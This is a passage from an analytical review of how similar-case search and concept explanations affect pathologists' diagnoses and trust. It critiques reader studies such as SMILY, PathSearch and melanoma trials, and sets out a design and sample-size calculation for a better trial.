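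These ratings do not show what else changed when the slider moved, so the team showed the image sets to another pathologist without naming the concepts and asked what each slider had captured. For most sliders, the pathologist named the intended concept and nothing else. But for fused glands, the slider most relevant to the border between patterns 3 and 4, the pathologist also named three other concepts, two of which tend to occur alongside fused glands.

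### Twelve pathologists and six contested images

In the main study, Cai and colleagues compared SMILY with a conventional interface that only listed the most similar images in order. The 12 participants had 1 to 20 years of experience after their training. After a 30-minute tutorial, each examined six prostate images, three with each interface.

The team chose images that pathologists had already disagreed about. Two lay on the border between grades, two contained a large irrelevant feature beside a small relevant one, and two showed a mixture of patterns. The participants gave these average ratings, again from 1 to 7:

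| Question | SMILY | Conventional interface |
|---|---|---|
| How useful were the images for diagnosis? | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Did it help you think through the diagnosis? | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| How much effort did it take? | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| How capable is the system? | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| How benevolent is the system? | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Would you continue using it? | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Frustration did not differ, and all 12 participants preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally".

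Diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55) and participants' confidence (p = 0.7) did not differ significantly between the interfaces. But the 12 participants diagnosed only three images each with each interface, or 36 diagnoses per interface. If they were right about 60% of the time, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be roughly plus or minus 23 percentage points, even if we treat every diagnosis as independent. SMILY could therefore have improved or harmed accuracy considerably without the study detecting it. The "correct" grades were also open to dispute, because pathologists had previously disagreed about these images.

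The ratings may be biased. The team called the interfaces "Version A" and "Version B" to avoid influencing the participants, but anyone could see that one had more features. SMILY also offered all the tools together, so the ratings do not show how much the concept sliders contributed, and cropping alone might have produced much of the benefit.

### Testing hypotheses and probing the search

Participants mostly paged through results with the conventional interface, skipping irrelevant ones, but with SMILY they usually stayed on the first page and changed the search. They often cropped a region first, then made finer adjustments with examples or sliders.

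Each round of refining by example took a median of 86 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for a slider. Participants had to find good examples and then judge whether the results had improved. One participant got stuck because every example he chose had a lot of stroma, like the original image. Switching to a slider solved the problem.

Some participants used the fused glands slider to move through cases ranging from separate glands to fused ones, and looked at how earlier pathologists had graded them so they could judge where the new case belonged. For the biopsy with crowded glands, this would not show whether the glands had fused or the slice had cut them at an angle, unless the labels distinguished the two.

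The sliders also worked as a checklist. One participant said that seeing the slider for "luminal flattening" could remind them to consider that feature. Another said the tools "helped me think a lot, maybe too much".

Unexpected results could mean that the search had gone wrong or that the participant had missed something. One participant kept getting images of prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia (PIN), abnormal cells inside existing glands that can precede cancer, and said, "Now I'm questioning myself." To find out which it was, participants cropped out the tissue they suspected of misleading the search and tried again. If the PIN images disappeared, that tissue had probably caused the search to return them.

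Like the tests in which developers hide part of an image, this can show what the search responded to, but not whether the suspicious gland contains PIN. Cai and colleagues did not check whether the participants' theories about the software were right. Some were elaborate, and one participant suspected that the software was trying to imitate the human brain.

### When a slider goes wrong

A slider can return the wrong images when its concept resembles another. The slider for fused glands, at its highest setting, sometimes returned harmless stroma because small dots in the stroma looked like extremely fused glands. The team suggests including such look-alikes in the counterexamples used to train the vectors.

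Moving a slider a long way also risks putting the query far from any real image. In the earlier example, a setting of +2 would move the query to (1.4, 2.1), which is 1.44 away from even the image with many fused glands. The search would still return the nearest images, whatever they showed.

The negative end of a slider can be ambiguous too. Participants in the design sessions expected less "fused glands" to mean separate glands, but sometimes they got tissue with no glands at all. Both kinds of tissue lack fused glands, so random counterexamples may include either. The team therefore trained relative vectors, using images of the opposite concept as counterexamples. Developers have to ask users what they expect at the negative end, since "absent" and "opposite" require different training images.

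Typing "no fused glands" may not solve this. *CXR-Retrieve* (Erez, Kimhi and colleagues, 2026) tested chest X-ray searches with phrases such as "atelectasis and no pneumonia". With a model trained to match X-rays to their reports, an average of 50.0% of the top five images were correct when the query named one finding, but only 20.0% when it also excluded another.

The model usually failed by returning images without a confirmed record of the finding the user wanted, rather than images with the excluded finding. Only 2.7% of the results had both findings on record. The extra words seem to have weakened the search for the wanted finding. Training on compatible and contradictory descriptions raised the share of correct images to 42.0%. The test counted a finding as absent if the report didn't mention it, so these figures may be too generous. The numbers may not hold for pathology, but developers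 could run the same test on tissue.

### What newer search tools add

Pathologists can now search much larger archives by region. *Web engine for tumor pathology image retrievals on massive scales* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced HERE, a public website from the US National Cancer Institute. Users upload an image region, and the software searches 21.2 terabytes of slides through a 12.1-gigabyte index. Three pathologists tried it with 101 query images and rated the top five slides without knowing which search engine had found them. They judged 58.4% of HERE's results to be at least highly similar to the query. They rated general similarity, so their ratings do not show whether a user could direct the search to one feature.

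The exact size of a region may matter less than its content. In the salivary gland study, Roesel and colleagues found that doubling the width of software-chosen regions raised the share of correct first results from 48.3% to 50.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Other new tools accept words as queries. analytica-world's *Searching tissue with words* describes LazySlide, an open-source tool that lets researchers search for terms such as "calcification". Wang and colleagues report that in PathSearch, the first slide returned had the correct cancer type for 88.8% of text queries, and the correct label for 81.2% in the test with benign and malignant prostate slides. Both figures are less than three percentage points below those for image queries. These tests measured whether the diagnosis matched, and matching a diagnosis is easier than finding a particular degree of gland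 fusion.

A slider starts from a particular image and changes one aspect of it. The closest text equivalent is a query that combines an image with a written instruction. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Histopathology Multi-modal Embedding for Pathology Composed Retrieval*, tested 488 such queries based on a collection of textbook images. Their system, HOMIE, processes the image and text together and ranked the correct image first for 52.7% of queries. The best of the older models added the image and text embeddings, much as a slider adds a concept vector, and reached 47.9%, or about 23 fewer queries.

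Simple addition can still fail badly. In one example, the pathology model CONCH returned the original image instead of one that matched the instruction. The benchmark's instructions also included requests such as a magnified view of abnormal cells, so the scores do not show how well HOMIE would handle "the same tissue, but with less fusion". No pathologists used HOMIE on cases.

The wording of a description also affects which patches it retrieves. In *ConMIL* (Han, Jolley and colleagues, 2026), a pathologist revised descriptions written by language models after looking at the patches each one retrieved. For a type of breast cancer that grows in single file, the first description mentioned "lines of small dark purple nuclei" and often retrieved irrelevant tissue. The pathologist's version described tumour nuclei "arranged like a string of beads" and found the pattern more reliably. A second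 pathologist repeated the process independently. On both datasets, each pathologist needed at most two rounds before all of the top 20 patches matched the intended pattern.

ConMIL also uses negative descriptions, which play a similar role to the counterexamples behind a relative vector. Each patch receives the score:

score = similarity to the positive descriptions − 0.5 × similarity to the negative ones

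Suppose a tumour patch has similarities of 0.50 and 0.20, and a patch full of lymphocytes has 0.52 and 0.50. The lymphocyte patch would rank first on the positive description alone. Subtracting half the second similarity gives the tumour patch 0.40 and the lymphocyte patch 0.27, so the tumour patch ranks first. Han and colleagues built this to help a model classify slides, but a search engine could rank patches the same way.

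*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), which covers medical imaging more broadly, describes a search in which a language model translates a clinical request into features that software has found and named automatically. The search needs no example image or hand-labelled concepts, but a wrongly named feature would misdirect it.

*Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (2025) describes a model whose predictions doctors can change, whereas SMILY's sliders only change which past cases appear. The model compares a new image with reference images of each concept. If it mistakes a nodule on a chest X-ray for a mass, the doctor can reject "mass", and the model sets the similarities for that concept to zero and recalculates its prediction. Doctors can also mark areas for the model to emphasise or ignore.

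### Searching for confirmation

Users who can direct a search can steer it towards what they already believe. Participants in the SMILY study found it reassuring when each refinement brought up more cases with the diagnosis they had in mind, but this can happen whatever the new biopsy shows. Fused glands are part of the definition of pattern 4, so moving the slider towards fusion tends to bring up cases of pattern 4. In the worked example, the first result changed from 3 + 3 to 4 + 4 although the biopsy was the same.

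One participant recognised the danger and wondered how much of the result was "my subjective interpretation". Cai and colleagues saw no sign that SMILY had made decisions worse, but their study was too small to rule out this possibility.

An experiment with AI advice suggests the concern is realistic. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI estimate on screen. They followed the AI more closely when its estimate was similar to their own earlier mistake, and they became more confident when the two agreed. Some of this pattern could arise without bias, because a person who repeats an estimate will end up close to any advice that resembles it. Time pressure made the experts rely on the AI more overall but weakened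 the link between that reliance and their earlier mistakes.

The search display could make one-sided searching easier to notice. Cai and colleagues propose pointing out refinements the user has not tried and alerting them when a refinement brings up more cases of a diagnosis they were not considering. The software could also keep the original results visible beside the refined ones. For the crowded glands, a pathologist could then move the slider in both directions and compare the closest cases of pattern 3 and pattern 4 with the biopsy, instead of counting how many of each the last search returned.

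## Whether the explanations improve diagnosis

The SMILY study was too small to show whether the tool improved pathologists' diagnoses. That requires a reader study, in which clinicians diagnose a set of cases under controlled conditions, for example with and without a tool. Researchers have run reader studies with tissue images for tools that show similar cases. No such study seems to have measured pathologists' accuracy with concept explanations, so the evidence on those has to come from skin images and radiology.

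### Four pathologists and 50 slides

Wang and colleagues tested PathSearch with four pathologists from three medical centres. On 25 slides of lymph nodes, the pathologists decided whether breast cancer had spread. On another 25, they graded liver cancer from I to IV on the Edmondson–Steiner scale, which measures how far the tumour departs from normal liver tissue. They first read all the slides unaided. A month later they read the same slides in a new order, with the five most similar slides that PathSearch had found. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 25:

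| Pathologist | Liver, unaided | Liver, with similar slides | Lymph nodes, unaided | Lymph nodes, with similar slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-career A | 11 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Early-career B | 12 | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Mid-career (6 years) | 14 | 18 | 24 | 25 |
| Senior (16 years) | 14 | 22 | 19 | 24 |
| Mean accuracy | 51% | 81% | 85% | 91% |

Each task had 25 slides, so one slide changes a pathologist's accuracy by four percentage points. The pathologist whose accuracy on lymph nodes fell from 92% to 88% got one fewer slide right. The group gained six correct answers on the lymph nodes, and the senior pathologist accounted for five.

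A gain of six in 100 readings could easily be due to chance. The totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction, but at best, seven wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. Even then, an exact test for paired answers gives p = 0.07, and that test assumes the 100 readings were independent, which they were not.

The liver result is much less likely to be luck. Even in the worst case, where 49 wrong answers became right and 19 right answers became wrong, the same test would give a p-value below 0.001. The pathologists almost certainly graded these liver slides better the second time, but it is less clear that the similar slides were the reason.

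### What else could explain the liver result

The pathologists always read the slides without help first. A month between readings is probably long enough for them to forget most individual slides, but they may still have got better at the task with practice, or tried harder when they knew that a tool was being tested. No group read the slides twice without help, so the effect of the tool can't be separated from the effect of a second attempt.

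The similar slides may also have taught the pathologists how to use the grading scale. Their agreement on the liver grades was poor at first (κ = 0.196), which suggests that they drew the lines between grades in different places. All the slides in the retrieval test for this task came from one hospital. If the pathologists saw similar slides from the same archive, they could learn where that hospital draws its lines, and its grades were the standard for a correct answer. Agreement rose to κ = 0.538. Seeing the same five examples would tend to make four people agree more even if the examples were misleading, but here the pathologists also moved towards the hospital's grades. At least three of the four were right on 14 slides before seeing the examples and on 20 afterwards.

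This effect might be useful to a department that wants its staff to grade consistently. But it differs from helping a pathologist see something in the tissue, and it might disappear if the examples came from a hospital with different grading habits.

A third possibility is that the pathologists copied the diagnoses attached to the similar slides. On the full set of liver slides, which were divided into two risk groups, the closest match was in the correct group in 88.7% of searches. It would have the exact grade less often, but perhaps often enough for copying to beat the pathologists' unaided accuracy of 51%. Copying explains the lymph node results less well. A majority vote among the five closest slides was right for 84.1% of the full collection, about the same as the pathologists' unaided accuracy, but they reached 91% when they could see the similar slides.

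The study had no arm in which pathologists saw the similar slides without their diagnoses, so its results don't separate the effect of comparing images from the effect of reading labels. In the biopsy with crowded glands, a pathologist might notice a strand of stroma between the glands by comparing it with five archived biopsies, whereas only counting their grades amounts to using a nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction.

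### Rare tumours of the mouth

More pathologists took part in a test of Luigi-Oral, a search tool for tumours of the mouth. A pathologist who works alone may never have seen some of these tumours, so similar cases could help. In *Preclinical Evaluation of an Interactive Image Search System of Oral Pathology*, Herdiantoputri, Komura and colleagues (2025) asked 15 general pathologists and 13 oral pathologists to diagnose ten past cases from two institutions. The pathologists worked remotely and chose what to search for. The tool's archive held 54,676 image patches from 603 cases in 85 tumour categories.

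According to the abstract, the tool increased the accuracy of the pathologists' first choice by 12.05% (p = 0.002), and accuracy by 21.61% when any of their top three diagnoses could count (p < 0.001). However, the abstract gives no baseline and does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If accuracy started at 50%, an increase of 12.05% would bring it to 62% if measured in percentage points, but to 56% if relative. Papers in this field use both conventions. Wang and colleagues, for example, use the relative one when they describe PathSearch's overall effect as a 26.5% increase in accuracy, which was a rise of 18 points, from 68% to 86%.

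On either reading, the larger gain was in the top three. The tool seems to have been better at helping pathologists shortlist the right tumour than at helping them choose the final diagnosis. The pathologists who helped to design SMILY had wanted the same kind of help.

Herdiantoputri and colleagues found that the tool helped more with tumours that had few examples in the archive. This is encouraging because a lone pathologist is least likely to know those tumours. But the ten test cases covered at most ten of the 85 categories, and only some of those had few examples in the archive, so one or two unusual cases could have produced the pattern.

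Some of the remaining errors happened because pathologists searched with an unsuitable part of the image. In other cases the tumour had a rare form that the tool matched badly, or the diagnosis depended on clinical information. The tool also sometimes failed to return convincing images from the right category.

### Similar cases in radiology

A study of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) avoided the problem of fixed order. In *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025) asked 36 radiologists to diagnose eight cases each from a set of 48. Each radiologist had the search tool for four of the eight cases, and half had it for their first four. Nobody saw the same case twice. Three radiologists read each case with the tool and three without it. A specialist who did not know which answers were given with the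 tool marked an answer as correct if it would have led to the right treatment.

The radiologists could use Google and medical reference sites throughout, so the study compared the tool with what they would normally do, not with nothing. The results depend on how the readings are grouped:

| Comparison | Without the search tool | With the search tool |
|---|---|---|
| All readings, by whether the tool was available | 63.2% (91 of 144) | 73.6% (106 of 144) |
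| Readings with only other references, against only the tool | 55.9% (57 of 102) | 70.6% (72 of 102) |
| Readings with only other references, against the tool plus other references | 55.9% (57 of 102) | 83.3% (25 of 30) |

The study's abstract leads with the larger gains, which come from grouping readings by the references that radiologists chose to use. This grouping probably overstates the tool's benefit. When the tool was unavailable, the radiologists looked nothing up for 43 of the 144 readings because they recognised the diagnosis at once, and the totals imply that they were right about 80% of the time. When the tool was available, they skipped all references for only 11 readings. The comparison therefore excluded many easy cases from the group without the tool but kept such cases in the group with it.

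Comparing readings by whether the tool was available is fairer because the researchers controlled availability. On that basis, the gain was 10.4 points (p = 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05). The time per case hardly changed (257 seconds with the tool and 260 without). Accuracy fell on nine of the 48 cases, including three where it dropped from two correct answers out of three to none. With only three readings per case with the tool and three without, some of these drops are bound to be due to chance, but Rumberger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether irrelevant results had misled the radiologists.

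They also cite an earlier study of lung disease on CT scans, in which a search tool raised accuracy from 46.1% to 60.9%. In 2020, however, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues reported that clinicians diagnosing skin lesions gained more from seeing the model's probability for each diagnosis than from seeing similar images. A search tool can help more than a web search and still help less than a plain prediction, so a study of retrieval needs to compare it with both.

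Reviews can make the evidence for similar cases look stronger than it is. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) examined 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and found the most consistently positive results for "example-based" methods. But this category includes both similar past cases and counterfactuals, which are images that software alters until the model's answer changes. The study they rank as the strongest evidence tested counterfactuals on 118 people who were not medical experts. A smaller study of 16 clinicians outside pathology used similar cases and reported that accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

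### Concept explanations without tissue

Only six of the 51 studies in the review tested concept-based explanations. The studies it lists under concept vectors or concept bottleneck models covered prostate MRI, chest X-rays, fetal ultrasound, melanoma and diseases of the gut, and none used tissue slides. The review includes a study of Gleason grading, which tested heatmaps instead. The Concept MIL study used tissue slides but did not measure whether the explanations helped pathologists diagnose more slides correctly.

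The prostate MRI studies come closest to comparing heatmaps with concepts. In one, ten radiologists rated heatmap-type explanations poorly, mainly because the highlights were in the wrong place. In a companion study, also with ten radiologists, such explanations did not improve lesion detection. A third study gave seven radiologists interactive explanations based on concepts and reported that the radiologists scored the scans more accurately.

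Ud Din and colleagues conclude from this contrast that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. The conclusion is plausible, but these studies can't establish it. They used different designs, and none randomly assigned radiologists to heatmaps or concepts. A model whose heatmaps highlight the wrong place might also produce poor concept explanations. The favourable result comes from the smallest of the three studies, which has a high risk of bias under the review's own rules because it had fewer than ten clinicians.

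The review also describes a brain tumour study that shows why studies need an arm with the prediction alone. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans and were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction plus a heatmap. The difference between the two AI arms was not statistically significant. If the researchers had compared only the unaided readings with those that included the heatmap, they might have credited the heatmap with a gain of six points, when nearly all of it came from the prediction.

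### Two studies of melanoma

Dermatologists, like pathologists, justify a diagnosis by naming visual features, so studies of dermatologists are the closest available substitute for studies of pathologists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues built a system that looks for features such as grey patterns or white lines in close-up photographs of moles. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features, so its explanation lists the features that produced the diagnosis. It also outlines them on the photograph. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 images to train it.

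In the reader study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three phases: unaided, with the system's prediction, and with the prediction and its explanation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that a clinician identified correctly. The prediction raised it from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%. This further gain of 0.9 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). That p-value corresponds to a margin of error of about two points, so the explanation could have lowered accuracy by one point or raised it by almost three.

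A year later, members of the same team found a gain near the top of that range. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each while software tracked their eye movements. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanation, a significant gain of 2.8 percentage points (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

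The team offers several reasons why the explanations might have worked better in the new study. The new system was more accurate. It presented only the explanation it was most confident about, whereas the earlier one listed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones. The dermatologists also no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. Because these things all changed at once, the two studies can't show which change mattered, but the effect of shorter explanations would be easy to test separately.

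The 2.8-point gain is small for an individual dermatologist, amounting to less than half an image out of 16. The evidence for a gain was weaker among the 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye-tracking device, whose accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3% (p = 0.31), than among the 51 who used a webcam.

Both studies share PathSearch's weakness, because the dermatologists always saw the images with the prediction alone first and then again with explanations. Chanda and colleagues cite radiology research to argue that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen. Even so, a second look could easily improve the dermatologists' results by half an image.

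The dermatologists may also have improved by following the system more often. In the eye-tracking data, their diagnosis matched its prediction in 644 of 753 readings without explanations and in 658 with them. The system was right more often than the average dermatologist, so agreeing with it more would tend to raise their accuracy even if they learned nothing from the features. The 2024 study found that experienced users of the technique benefited slightly more from explanations, which would have suggested that they were using the features, but the 2025 study found no link between experience and benefit.

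### A trial that could settle the question

For pathology, a useful trial would take prostate biopsies near the border between patterns 3 and 4 and show them to pathologists under five conditions:

| Arm | What the pathologist sees beside the biopsy |
|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing |
| Prediction | The model's grade |
| Prediction with concepts | The model's grade and the concepts behind it |
| Cases without diagnoses | Five similar biopsies |
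| Cases with diagnoses | The same five biopsies and their grades |

The effect of the concepts is the difference in results between the "prediction with concepts" and "prediction" arms. Comparing the two arms with similar cases separates the value of the images from the value of their grades. If pathologists do just as well with the images alone, they are learning from comparing the images. If they improve only when they see the grades, a hospital could get much the same benefit from a prediction.

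The trial also needs correct answers that don't depend on the archive. For crowded glands, a panel could decide the answer from the neighbouring slices, which the participants would not see. Otherwise, a tool could appear to improve diagnosis just by teaching participants to grade the way the archive's graders did.

Each pathologist would read a biopsy in two of the arms, several weeks apart and in random order. Suppose an explanation adds 3 points and any second reading adds 5. If the explanation always comes second, the trial will measure a gain of 8. If half the pathologists start with the explanation, they will appear to lose 2 points (3 − 5) while the others appear to gain 8, and the average is the correct 3.

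The study must include biopsies that the model grades incorrectly, because an explanation can help when the model is right and do harm when it is wrong. Suppose explanations raise accuracy by 5 points on biopsies that the model grades correctly and lower it by 10 on the rest. The overall effect is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = +3.5 points if the model is right 90% of the time, but 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 point if it is right 60% of the time. The researchers should use real mistakes by the model, with the explanations it gave for them, and report results separately for the two groups of biopsies. They can include a higher proportion of mistakes than the model normally makes, to get a better estimate, and then weight the results to match its usual error rate.

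Explanations that help in a well-designed reader study may still have no effect in practice. The review by Ud Din and colleagues describes an emergency department where 45 physicians saw AI predictions with heatmaps while reading real patients' chest X-rays. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

### How many readings it would take

When a pathologist reads the same biopsy with and without the explanation, the pair of answers is informative only if one is right and the other wrong. Statisticians call such pairs discordant. If the pathologist is right only with the explanation in 20% of pairs and only without it in 10%, then 30% of pairs are discordant and the explanation raises accuracy by 10 percentage points.

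A trial should have a good chance of detecting a gain of that size if it exists. The usual choice is 80% power, meaning that 80% of such trials would find a significant difference, with a two-sided 5% threshold for significance. If d is the share of discordant pairs and g is the gain, the number of pairs needed is

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²)]² / g²

With d = 0.30 and g = 0.10:

n = [1.96 × √0.30 + 0.84 × √0.29]² / 0.01 ≈ 233

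The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, for the 5% threshold and 80% power respectively. Detecting a smaller gain takes far more readings, because the gain is squared in the denominator. With the same share of discordant pairs, a trial would need about 3,000 pairs to detect the 2.8 points found for melanoma. Testing several comparisons also raises the number. If the researchers divide the 5% threshold equally among three comparisons, each needs about 311 pairs instead of 233.

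The formula assumes that every pair is independent, as if 233 different pathologists had each read a different biopsy. In practice, a few pathologists read the same set of biopsies. A bad explanation of one biopsy may mislead all of them, and a pathologist who ignores explanations will ignore them on every biopsy. Each additional reading therefore adds less new information than the formula assumes.

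To allow for this, let R be the number of pathologists and C the number of biopsies. Let a be the correlation between different pathologists' gains on the same biopsy, and b the correlation between one pathologist's gains on different biopsies. If every pathologist reads every biopsy in both arms, the number of pairs needed becomes

R × C = 233 × [1 + (R − 1)a + (C − 1)b]

Suppose a is 0.05 and b is 0.02, which are invented but modest values. Ten pathologists would then need to read 63 biopsies each, or 630 pairs, nearly three times the original number. The researchers could estimate the real correlations in a pilot study, as the team that measured lymphocyte density did before choosing the size of its main study.

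More biopsies can't always make up for too few pathologists. With b at 0.02, the four pathologists in the PathSearch study could provide the equivalent of at most 4 / 0.02 = 200 independent pairs, however many slides they read. The ten cases in the Luigi-Oral study have the same limit (10 / 0.05 = 200), however many pathologists read them. Under these assumptions, neither design could reliably detect a 10-point gain that would hold for other pathologists and other cases.

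## Whether the explanations produce warranted trust

Researchers can also use a reader study to ask pathologists how much they trust a model, but the answers don't show whether that trust is warranted. Pathologists rated SMILY as far more benevolent than the conventional interface, with no measurable difference in accuracy. To find out whether trust is warranted, researchers have to observe whether pathologists follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

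### Trust, confidence and reliance

Studies of "trust" may measure any of four things:

- stated trust, or how far people say they trust the model
- confidence, or how sure they are of their own diagnosis
- willingness to use the tool at work
- reliance, or how often they follow the model's advice

The first three are opinions and the fourth is behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures behaviour by counting how often participants used an AI system's predictions, and opinion by asking how willing they were to rely on the system. It defines overreliance as accepting incorrect output or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate.

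More reliance is not always better. In this invented example, a pathologist grades 100 biopsies as either 3 + 3 or 3 + 4, with advice from a model that is right about 80 of them:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 66 | 74 |
| Right advice rejected | 14 | 6 |
| Wrong advice followed | 6 | 17 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 14 | 3 |
| Correct grades | 80 | 77 |
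| Trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 4.4 |

With the explanation, the pathologist follows the model's advice on 91 biopsies, up from 72. The pathologist accepts eight more right answers but also 11 more wrong ones, so three fewer biopsies get the correct grade. The explanation would still look like a success in a study that recorded only the trust rating, and it might in one that recorded only how often the pathologist followed the advice.

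Even these counts can be misleading, because a pathologist who agrees with the model may have reached the same answer independently. To measure the model's influence, researchers need to know what the pathologist would have said without it.

### PathNarratives

In *PathNarratives*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) describe a way to record both what pathologists decide and why. They noticed that pathology reports state the diagnosis but usually leave out the features behind it, which pathologists mention only when discussing the case with other doctors.

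Their labels therefore have two layers. The decision layer records the diagnosis and the areas of abnormal tissue. It has three broad classes (normal, adenoma and adenocarcinoma) and 12 subtypes. The reason layer has 77 labels for the features that support the decisions, such as "irregular arrangement of glands". The software also records the pathologists' spoken comments and where they look on the slide.

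Eight pathologists labelled 174 slides of colorectal tissue in this way. Marking the broad areas took an average of 1.7 minutes per slide, and adding the subtypes and reasons took 46. A tool for labelling similar neighbouring glands together cut the second stage to between a sixth and a half of its original time. The team used the labels to train one model to classify tissue and another to write captions giving the reasons.

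The same eight pathologists then rated the results on a test slide, which the software had divided into 13 abnormal areas. They rated "trust and confidence" together, with an average score of 3.88 for the basic classification and 4.63 when they saw more detail. The study also reports a rise from 4.25 to 4.38 as the team added written reasons and a heatmap of where pathologists had looked, but it does not explain how the two pairs of scores relate.

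Eight people gave whole-number ratings, so the first rise is six points in total and the second is one point from one pathologist. The written reasons, which most resemble a concept explanation, seem to correspond to the smaller rise. The raters had also created the training labels, so they had already used the captions' vocabulary themselves.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the extra detail helped the pathologists diagnose correctly. Some of the model's captions would have made a good test. Pathologists had labelled one area a low-grade adenoma, which is benign, but the model's caption listed reduced cytoplasm and thickened chromatin and gave the diagnosis as moderately differentiated adenocarcinoma, which is cancer. The caption for another area had the right diagnosis but gave irregular glands as the reason, whereas the pathologist had cited invasion of a deeper layer. A pathologist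 who trusts the captions more because they sound professional could accept both the wrong diagnosis and the mismatched reason.

### What clinicians say about explanations

In *The explainability paradox*, Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work in pathology about explanations for an AI tool that assesses Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. They showed respondents seven example explanations and asked how understandable, informative and valuable each one was.

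In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) report that about 70% of respondents agreed that the explanations increased their trust and about 10% disagreed. They list the participants as "6+25". If the percentages come from the group of 25, 70% is only 17 or 18 people. Their summary also describes highlights showing where the model was more or less certain, so the figure should not be read as a result for concepts or similar cases.

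Evans and colleagues treat the findings as a warning to developers, who they say face "challenging dilemmas", and propose principles for safer design. One dilemma arises because an explanation can score well on the survey's questions about clarity and informativeness whether or not the model is right. A developer who relies only on these ratings may therefore choose the most persuasive explanation.

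In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, pathologists compared visual explanations for Gleason grading and preferred one type of heatmap. The study concludes that explanations can enhance trust, but the pathologists' preference does not show that this heatmap would help them catch more of the model's mistakes.

Rosenbacke and colleagues found only ten studies in all of medicine that measured how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five and did not change in three. In the other two it could rise or fall, depending on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and they measured different things. One surveyed 295 physicians about their trust and intention to use AI, while another used radiologists' confidence as a stand-in for trust and found that confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

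Two of the ten studies show that trust and good decisions do not always occur together. In one, 41 physicians and pharmacists accepted chemotherapy advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them spot wrong advice. They had found explanations by example among the easiest to understand. In the other, a study of X-rays, annotations made physicians who were not radiologists more accurate but not more confident, so measuring confidence alone would not have revealed the benefit.

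### How often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without checking it properly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured it with the task described earlier, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI. Many genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value.

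In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts moved across the 25% threshold to agree with the model. They went from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times, the latter in about 7% of the 560 estimates.

With the AI and no time limit, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and their average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. But when they followed the AI and moved an estimate across the threshold that matters for testing, they were wrong more often than right.

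These results can coexist because the experts tended to compromise. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert moved towards the AI:

Reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Here I is the expert's initial estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the expert's final estimate. A reliance of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. The average was 0.51. Suppose the true value is 18%, the expert first says 20% and the AI says 40%. An expert who settles on 30% has a reliance of 0.5 and has moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong one. The laboratory might then run a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells and miss a mutation.

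A ten-second countdown did not make harmful changes more common (19 with it and 19 without), but the final estimates in those cases were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4). More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

Some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway, because people's estimates vary from day to day and nobody repeated the task without AI to measure that variation. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* that the experiment may also have made participants less careful than they would be at work. On the other hand, the denominator of the 7% includes all the estimates for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the risk must be higher when someone with a correct judgement gets wrong advice.

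*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, in which eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart and in random order. Their accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it.

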